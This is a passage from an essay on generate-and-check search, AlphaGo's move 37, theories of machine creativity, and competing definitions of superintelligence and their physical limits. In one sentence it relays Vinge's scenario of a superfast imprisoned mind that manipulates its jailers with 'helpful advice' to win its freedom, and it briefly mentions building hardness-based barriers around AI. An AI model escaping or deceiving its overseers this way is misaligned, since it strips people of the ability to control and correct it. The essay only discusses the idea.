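Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 5, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A popular move has a probability of 30% and an average result of 0.1. An unpopular move, not yet tried, has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and starts with an average of 0. Ignoring all other moves, the search first tries the unpopular move after about 46,000 simulations. If the result is 0.3, the search goes on examining it, and it may overtake the popular move. If the result is −0.2, the search won't return to it until about 1.5 million simulations have passed, so the search could easily miss a brilliant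 move that looks bad at first.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move's average result must have been very high to make up for its low probability. It also discusses whether the same trained program would have played the move again in the same position. The program might not have, because chance entered the search, partly through the rollouts.

Most of the knowledge in AlphaGo's checker came from games it played against itself. Silver describes this training as millions of "micro discoveries", each building on the last. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games. Over 40 days it discovered the standard corner sequences that people refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. By the definitions used here, its training was guided search, even though it began with random play.

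Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's figures. So the low probability that made move 37 famous doesn't distinguish AlphaGo's play from Lee's.

### Whether the search amounts to insight

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight, which psychologists define as the sudden appearance of a complete solution without trial and error. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. A raven pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, stood on it, and reached down for the next, repeating this without a mistake until it had the food. To explain such a success, researchers look for the ability to try out actions in the mind and an understanding of general properties of things, such as weight and rigidity, that apply in unfamiliar situations.

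Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability because it simulates moves without committing to them. This makes it one of Dennett's Popperian creatures. But it lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player who holds all four corners gets extra points. A human player can adjust to this rule quickly, but AlphaGo could not, because it had learned only the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight found in animals but is still creative in another way.

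If AlphaGo fails even the first test because its simulated games are trial and error rather than insight, then the raven fails too, assuming that it really did imagine the steps. A stronger objection is that AlphaGo simulates thousands of games, while a raven presumably doesn't imagine thousands of ways to pull a string, so the efficiency criterion would rate the two very differently. AlphaGo's task was also easier in one respect, because its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, whereas the raven had to know how string behaves.

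The second test may be too strict. Suppose a person had a gift for Go and was hopeless at everything else, including Tibetan Go. It would be strange to say they never had an insight into Go. Generality seems to matter more to how useful insight is than to whether it occurs.

Halina's boldest claim is that AlphaGo achieved transformational creativity, because it overturned principles that professionals had trusted, such as the saying that "the second line is the route to defeat". This is true of the players, because Boden defines a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a group shares, and the players' way of thinking changed. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, notes in Dharna and colleagues' collection that human play has since improved. But AlphaGo itself searched the same space before and after, with the same 361 points and the same rules of Go. In Wiggins's terms, AlphaGo explored,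 and the people who studied its games changed their own rules.

### A random poem and an enumerated theorem

Whether AlphaGo was creative also depends on whether the process matters. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, reports that philosophers generally agree an approach isn't creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or the mechanical checking of every possibility. This is step 2 of the three-step argument with "creative" in place of "intelligent". Duede cites philosophers including Berys Gaut, who in 2010 listed purpose, understanding, judgement and an ability to evaluate as marks of creative action.

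In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) requires much more. His ten requirements include observing the consequences of an action and reformulating the problem in response, which blind search can't do. They also include living well alongside people, but this seems more like a condition for a good machine than for a creative one, since many creative people have been hard to live with.

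*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) takes the opposite position and defines creativity by its effect on an observer. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) keep both standards but name them separately. They argue that systems built on language models already meet the standard for products, at least in its less demanding forms, but lack important parts of the creative process.

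Suppose that random typing produces a fine four-line poem of 120 characters. (This will never happen, because with 27 symbols any particular poem of that length is a 571-bit problem.) The poem is new, surprising and valuable, and it came about by luck. Wiggins distinguishes calling a painting creative, which usually means that it is new and valuable, from calling its maker creative. So the poem can be creative even though the typist isn't, since the typist would almost certainly produce gibberish if asked for another. A reader who found the poem among billions of pages of gibberish would deserve some of the credit.

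Many people value a poem about grief partly because somebody felt the grief and chose the words. The poem is less valuable to them if they learn that nobody did. Since value is one of Boden's conditions for creativity, even a judgement of the product can depend on the process that made it.

A theorem is different, because its proof is equally valid wherever it came from. Suppose the British Museum algorithm, which works through every possible proof in order of length, reaches an important theorem that nobody knew. The program would find the theorem again if restarted, so the discovery wasn't luck. The objection to calling it creative must then be that the search was mechanical, and Wiggins's rules make this objection more precise. A proof checker applies R, because it determines whether a string is a proof. It doesn't apply E, so the program outputs the important theorem along with endless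 trivialities like "2 + 2 = 4 or 2 + 2 = 5". Someone else has to recognize which result is worth having, or specify that result in advance.

Duede's example is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A computer can add the numbers one after another. Both get 5,050, and the answer doesn't show which method produced it. Someone who judges by products can reply that Gauss's real product was his method, which gives n(n + 1)/2 for any n. That is a good reply, but it counts part of the process as part of the product. It also fails when the products are identical, as they would be if the enumerating program printed Gauss's own proof.

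Mechanical checking can also be part of a creative approach. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. There are infinitely many maps, so they couldn't check them all. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list, and a computer then confirmed that no arrangement on the list could occur in a smallest counterexample. Duede doesn't regard this as mere brute force, because the mathematicians had worked out what to check and why checking it was enough.

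The process requirement therefore depends mostly on the word "centrally". Move 37 came from a search with random elements and a great deal of mechanical simulation. But AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee, so random rollouts were hardly the source of good play. The ban on luck and brute force doesn't exclude move 37, though Gaut's demand for understanding might, depending on how the dispute about insight is resolved.

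### Changing the space

In 2026, much of the debate about machine creativity was about transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi think language-model agents can't yet achieve it. These agents predict likely continuations of text, so the two researchers think they can fill gaps between known examples or extend a pattern, but can't add or drop the dimensions that define a field. GPT-5.2, for example, found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases and generalising it. An agent that writes its own software tools still uses the same model of human language to write them.

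The conclusion may be right, but a model trained to predict likely text can still produce unlikely text. Unless the software removes rare words, the model gives every possible text some chance, however small. Something must then pick out the good texts among the unlikely ones. AlphaGo's policy network also began as a predictor of human moves, and the checker selected a move to which the network had given a very low probability. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves acknowledge that further training may push a model away from human habits. The more serious obstacle is that nobody has a test for a new style of painting or a new kind of geometry comparable to checking who won a game of Go.

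*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into instructions for language models. The transformational version keeps a task's fixed requirements, changes one of the assumptions around them, and searches for solutions under the new assumption. With GPT-4o, it did best on two loosely constrained design tasks, controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge and reducing peak demand for electricity. These results rest on ten attempts per method and task. On 100 tasks that asked a different model for scientific hypotheses, exploration under fixed rules did best, winning 32.7% of its comparisons, compared with 25.5% for the next method. When the transformational version failed on these tasks, the model had sometimes searched broadly enough to find a meaningful new rule but not deeply enough to carry its consequences into the answer.

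In these experiments the model was told to change a rule. In *The next Fourier transform*, Fanelli (2026) asks whether, without such a hint, a system could recognise that the accepted way of representing a family of problems is the obstacle, and replace it. His example is a guitar string plucked into a triangle. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians had several good descriptions of how strings move but no common language for them. Fourier analysis provided one by writing a shape as a sum of smooth waves. For a string plucked in the middle, the first three waves that contribute have heights in the ratio 1 : 1/9 : 1/25, and together they reach 93% of the height of the peak. The same waves describe how heat spreads along a bar, so a method for one problem became useful for the other.

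Fanelli makes this precise with a cost c(P → Q), the difficulty of adapting a way of thinking from problem P to problem Q. An innovation is a conceptual revolution if it changes some of these costs by more than a set amount, affects a large enough share of a list of problems fixed beforehand, and continues to do so as the field develops. If the list has ten problems and the required share is half, a proof that settles one and leaves the rest as isolated as before doesn't qualify, however hard it was. Nobody has a scale for measuring the costs, so for now the definition helps organise historical judgement but mostly doesn't replace it.

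*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the related claim that open-ended intelligence changes the space that it later searches. Modest versions of this already exist. Solomonoff's proposal to store earlier solutions as building blocks would change which programs are short, and so which ones Levin search tries first. This is a small change, but it shows that a search space can change through a mechanism we understand. Claims of transformational creativity still need checking. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* examines one system that combines its users' inputs by fixed rules, and classes it as combinational.

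*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects to Boden's whole vocabulary, arguing that it makes it easy to classify AI as "sophisticated search", then as "not really creative", and so to keep treating it as only a tool. The objection is partly right about critics who reserve the word "creative" for transformational creativity. Boden didn't, and by that standard most human composers and mathematicians wouldn't be creative either.

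The mathematical results of 2026 don't yet settle the question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a claimed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and most of them answer questions that people had already posed. By Fanelli's definition, such results change the status of a problem without necessarily changing how problems relate to one another. His definition also requires the change to last, so even if one of these proofs contained an idea as important as the Fourier transform, nobody could have confirmed that within the year.

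## Whether generate-and-check could amount to superintelligence

A machine could settle a famous conjecture every week, win every game and design new drugs, all by producing candidates and discarding the failures. Whether to call it superintelligent depends partly on whether the definition restricts how a system gets its results. The best-known definitions mostly specify only how good the results must be.

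### What the definitions require

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966, sometimes dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His definition depends only on what the machine can do, so it doesn't exclude a machine that works by trial and error.

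In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the cleverest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He added that this definition leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes his 2014 definition, which requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains of interest".

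Both versions measure performance but apply only to an "intellect". Someone who accepts step 2 of the three-step argument could reply that a blind search isn't an intellect, so it couldn't be a superintelligent one however well it performed. Leaving the implementation open doesn't settle this, because it may mean only that the intellect can run on any hardware. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's 2014 book uses three different conceptions of intelligence and gives little space to defining the word.

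Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as people do in a company. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes this last form as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

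Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, set a higher standard. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every task people care about, which rules out specialists such as AlphaGo. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem, with only the technology of 2010 so that they can't build an ASI to solve it for them. An ASI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. This account doesn't restrict the ASI's method either, but it does limit a resource, time, which Good's definition does not.

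### A blind search with unlimited computing

Suppose a machine lists every possible text, shortest first, and its checker accepts a text only if it correctly answers a given question. If its computing takes no time, the machine immediately answers any question that has a written answer the checker can recognise.

| Definition | What it restricts | Is the machine superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Performance | Yes |
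| Bostrom's superintelligence | Performance, by an "intellect" | Yes, if the machine counts as an intellect |
| Speed form | Performance and time, compared with a human mind | Yes, if doing what a mind does means getting the same results |
| Collective form | Performance, and being made of smaller intellects | No, because it takes no intellect to list texts |
| Quality form | Speed, and a difference in the quality of the intelligence | Yes if quality means harder tasks, no if it means better thinking |
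| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Performance and time | Yes |

The same machine has no intelligence by Newell and Simon's definition, because it makes no choices about what to try. Anyone who accepts both their definition and Good's has to accept that a machine can be superintelligent without being intelligent. This is consistent because the two definitions use related words for different things.

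The perfect checker is the weak point of the thought experiment. A small program can check a mathematical proof, but a checker that always recognises the best plan for reforming a country's pensions must know how millions of people will respond to each plan. Faster computing can't supply facts that nobody has collected, and Genewein and colleagues list this kind of ignorance among the limits on any ASI. In such cases, the thought experiment assumes a superintelligent checker, which is already part of the machine whose superintelligence is in question.

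Even in mathematics, the machine couldn't answer every question. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some statements that can't be proved or disproved from them. If the machine can complete any finite number of steps instantly but not infinitely many, it will search forever for a proof or disproof of such a statement.

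### What physics allows

Bostrom (2014) shows in *Superintelligence* how quickly a blind search becomes too large for real computers. A system with five axioms and one rule has 5^5 (3,125) possible five-line proofs, but 5^50 (about 8.9 × 10^34) possible fifty-line proofs. He concludes that a program needs knowledge of the subject and flexible, abstract ways of representing problems. So he didn't expect brute force to meet his definition of superintelligence, although the definition may allow it.

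Better hardware helps less than one might expect. Under Bremermann's limit, a theoretical maximum in Genewein and colleagues' list, a kilogram of matter can process about 10^50 bits a second. The table shows how far a blind search could get in one year. The figures for the last two machines rest on the generous assumption that testing a candidate takes only one bit of processing. The texts consist of capital letters and spaces, like the Weasel sentence.

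| Machine | Candidates tested in a year | Longest text it could find | Longest proof in Bostrom's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion tests a second | 3 × 10^16 | 11 characters | 23 lines |
| A billion billion tests a second | 3 × 10^25 | 17 characters | 36 lines |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 4 × 10^57 | 40 characters | 82 lines |
| The mass of the Earth at Bremermann's limit | 3 × 10^82 | 57 characters | 117 lines |

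Formal proofs often run to thousands of lines, and most useful answers in other fields are longer than 57 characters, so the physical limits on computing turn every "yes" in the earlier table into a "no". The machine fails the definitions because it can't deliver the results, not because its search is blind.

organism.earth's *Irving John Good* reproduces a remark by Good that helps to explain why the verdicts change. He suggested that the evolutionary function of meaning and understanding might be economy. If he was right, a machine with unlimited computing would have no use for understanding, whereas a machine with an ordinary budget could hardly do without it.

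Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to AI, counting better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5, and better algorithms 3. A blind search benefits only from the first two, which would together multiply its tries by about 550,000 in ten years, enough to find texts just four characters longer. But if a good proposer already finds the answer to some problem once in 550,000 tries, the same growth would make the whole search as feasible as a single try is today.

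This is why Genewein and colleagues can say that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, yet take the scaling of AI very seriously. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to an ASI. Such a collective could work largely by generate-and-check search, with capable systems proposing the candidates.

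But adding more searchers may not help in proportion. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader observed that the world now has perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not 1,000 Mozarts. The same reader had counted important scientific advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed limited recognition, because a field can employ more scientists than its members can pay attention to. In that case, the extra scientists added proposals but not the capacity to check them. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, so each new attempt had a lower chance of success. A third reader pointed out that both explanations fit the same counts. A shortage of easy discoveries would affect machines as much as people, but limited recognition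 might not, because copies of an AI system could also read and check one another's work.

### Vinge's dog

Those human-level systems start with a capable mind and gain speed and numbers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thought in 32 seconds. Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to describe. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

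The answer depends on whether the dog's chance p of reaching the insight on each try is very small or zero. The chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any fixed p above zero but stays at 0 if p = 0. A dog presumably can't form the thought that a number is prime, so it would never attempt a theorem about primes, even in a thousand years of thinking. With a typewriter and a perfect checker, the dog would eventually produce a proof by hitting keys at random, but a chicken would too, so the dog's mind would contribute nothing to the result.

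Vinge added that the result might be different "if the dog mind were cleverly rewired" first. Evolution produced humans from animals that couldn't do arithmetic in a similar way, by changing brains rather than running the same brain for longer. Speeding up a process that redesigns minds could therefore lead from a dog's mind to human insight.

The example of the dog also helps with a question the technology writer Benn Stancil asked in *Brute intelligence* (2026). That July, days after the Jacobian counterexample, the mathematician Dmitry Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove another conjecture. His first message told the model to "do a breakthrough", and his other three mostly told it to continue until it had a complete counterexample. Stancil compares this to a million scientists working in a million laboratories, rather than a million monkeys typing at random, and calls it "brute intelligence".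 He suggests that the model is not necessarily smarter than mathematicians, only faster, and asks what the difference is if it's fast enough.

For a single problem with a reliable check, there may be no difference that matters. Stancil's example is a computer that solves a thirty-year-old problem in a weekend. Thirty years is about 5,500 times as long as two days, so this speed is equivalent to about 12 bits of better judgement. To match a solver whose judgement is 100 bits better, the computer would need to be about 10^30 times as fast. Speed can therefore make up for a moderate gap in judgement, but not for the gap between a mathematician and a blind typist. It also can't help a searcher that, like the dog, has no chance of solving the problem.

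### Cleverness and hardness

Some people describe what these systems do without calling it intelligence. In December 2025 Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence, but that "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, was becoming a reality. A clever system may be unreliable and may rely on chance, brute force or tricks from its training data. If strict checking filters out its mistakes, it can still succeed at more and more tasks, on a scale no individual person could match. Tao compared the disappointment of learning how such a system works to that of learning how a magic trick is done.

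Tao's distinction between cleverness and intelligence is useful as advice to value these systems' ideas but not trust them unchecked. It works less well as a definition because it combines faults that don't always occur together. A method can be random but reliable, or fallible but well grounded. Human mathematicians also use ad hoc tricks, and Tao didn't say what genuine intelligence would require beyond avoiding these faults. If a system that combined cleverness with checking ever outperformed large groups of experts at virtually everything, it would be an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' account, even if Tao still declined to call it intelligent.

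Tao neither repeated nor withdrew the distinction when he discussed the Jacobian counterexample in July 2026. Stancil quotes him as saying that it looked like "a massive miracle" and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. That probably rules out brute force, one of the means Tao had listed under cleverness, but a model could still have found the map through chance and a collection of learned tricks.

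Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, would rather stop arguing about the word "intelligence". In his 2025 Pebblebed essay, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or test for it. He also suspects that people stop calling a process intelligent once they understand it, which would explain the disappointment Tao describes. Computational hardness, by contrast, has an exact meaning. If P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems are hard for every program, no matter who or what designed it. Adams argues that hard problems will limit a superintelligence as they limit people, and that engineers could use them to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

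He goes too far in saying that intelligence has no formal counterpart, since Legg and Hutter defined it formally and proved theorems about their definition, though the field hasn't agreed on which formula to use. Hardness also can't replace intelligence, because it classifies problems rather than the systems that solve them. It describes how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, so it gives little information about a single question, such as whether a particular conjecture is true. Superintelligence is a comparison with humans, so a system could outperform every expert without efficiently solving any NP-complete problem, because the experts can't do that either.

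### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the word "intelligence" but reject the idea of a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 2 at driving, while another scores 5 at both. The first has the higher average if the two skills count equally (5.5 against 5), but the second does if driving counts double (5 against 4.3).

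They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. In these terms, Block's lookup machine is familiar outwardly and extremely strange inwardly. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such mistakes prove that an AI lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it.

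Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against the idea of a precise human level, but less well against the idea of superintelligence, because a system that scored 10 at both mathematics and driving would beat the other two under any weights. They think such a system is unlikely and expect what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others. Genewein and colleagues also accept that progress may be uneven.

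A system that relies on generate-and-check search would probably have a strange mix of strengths, because they would depend on where good checkers exist rather than on what people find difficult. It might resolve conjectures that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades and still give poor advice about which job to take.

### Judging by performance alone

Anyone who wants to know how a machine will affect the world has good reason to look at its results and ignore its inner workings. A drug will cure the same patients whether a machine reasoned its way to the molecule or found it by rejecting a trillion alternatives. A bank whose secret key is exposed is in equal trouble whether the thief had a brilliant idea or a very fast computer. Vinge made a similar point about safety when he imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers. He had little doubt that the prisoner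 would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. The inner workings do matter when a search's failures also affect the world, for example because it tests its drugs on patients.

The argument against judging systems by performance alone is that past results may not predict how they will do on new tasks. Suppose two systems have identical records on proofs, programs and games, but one relies on searching until a check succeeds, while the other can also judge an answer when no check is available. They will perform very differently on tasks without a quick check. This difference can't be predicted from their records, but information about how they work would help.

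That is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't justify adding a process requirement to the definition, because "virtually all domains" already includes tasks without a quick check. A system that fails at those tasks isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition or by Genewein and colleagues', no matter how many theorems it proves. The seriousness of the problem depends on how badly a search does without a quick check, and on whether people can create a substitute.

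### Tasks without a quick check

**Long-range forecasts.** Suppose someone wants answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about the year 2050. A computer can list all 2^30 (about a billion) possible sets of answers in seconds. One set is completely right, but nobody can tell which until 2050, so the list is useless as a forecast.

A program could instead search for forecasting rules that would have predicted past events. But a blind search can easily find rules that worked by luck. If a million random rules each predict 20 past events with yes-or-no outcomes, about one of them will get all 20 right. Its chance of getting the next one right is still 50%. Testing more rules produces more lucky ones. The usual remedies are to use more data and to prefer simple rules, which means relying on an assumption about the world.

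AIXI makes its predictions using an ideal form of this remedy, which requires unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues note that this method has the lowest total prediction error when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. So brute force can make good forecasts without a quick check, but only with an assumption that favours simplicity and more computing power than any real machine has. Even then, it would get many forecasts wrong where the available data don't determine what happens next.

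Some actions can't be retried. A spacecraft, for example, usually gets one attempt at landing on a planet. Engineers can test thousands of landing plans in a simulator, but the simulator is then the checker, and its errors affect which plan they choose. Suppose the simulator's rating of each plan is the plan's true quality plus an error, and that both vary equally from plan to plan in a bell-shaped pattern. The plan with the highest rating will tend to be good, but on average half of its apparent advantage over a typical plan will come from the error. A larger search will tend to find a better plan, but also one with a larger error. If the simulator greatly overrates a few bad plans, a thorough search may select one of those instead of a good plan.

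People have the same difficulty, and they reduce it by dividing an unrepeatable action into parts they can repeat. For example, they can fire the engine on the ground and drop the parachute from an aeroplane. Stancil similarly suggests reshaping problems so that a computer can reason, test and reason again. This can greatly extend what a search can do. However, someone has to work out which parts can be tested separately, and some actions, such as declaring war, don't divide well.

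Slow checks would also limit the speed of Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Suppose the only reliable way to compare two designs is to give each a research project that takes a month. A company could test a thousand designs at once but complete only twelve generations a year. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the lack of feedback that keeps up with the system, and think it might stop AI systems from improving themselves. Quicker tests would allow more generations only if success on them reliably predicted success on the projects.

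**Choosing which question to ask.** A program can list questions as easily as answers. With unlimited computing power, it could answer every question it had a checker for, but people would still have to decide which answers to read. If computing power is limited, the program has to choose which questions to work on before it searches. Rybin's model needed almost no guidance while it worked, but as Stancil notes, someone had to know of the conjecture first.

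In mathematics, a program may be able to check, slowly, whether a question is a good one. One sign of a good question is that its answer helps to settle many others. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 open problems and 100 conjectures that might help with them. A program could assume each conjecture in turn and spend a day trying to solve each problem with it. This would take about 274 years on one computer, or 100 days on a thousand. The method would miss any conjecture whose importance depends on problems that nobody has thought of yet.

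Outside mathematics, whether a question is worth asking often depends on what people want. Genewein and colleagues considered defining an ASI as a system to which a large group of humans could add nothing, but decided against it, partly because even a very powerful ASI would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. A machine might still be able to choose good questions, since it could learn a lot about people's preferences by asking them. But those people would then be the checker, and they can consider only a tiny fraction of the questions a machine can propose.
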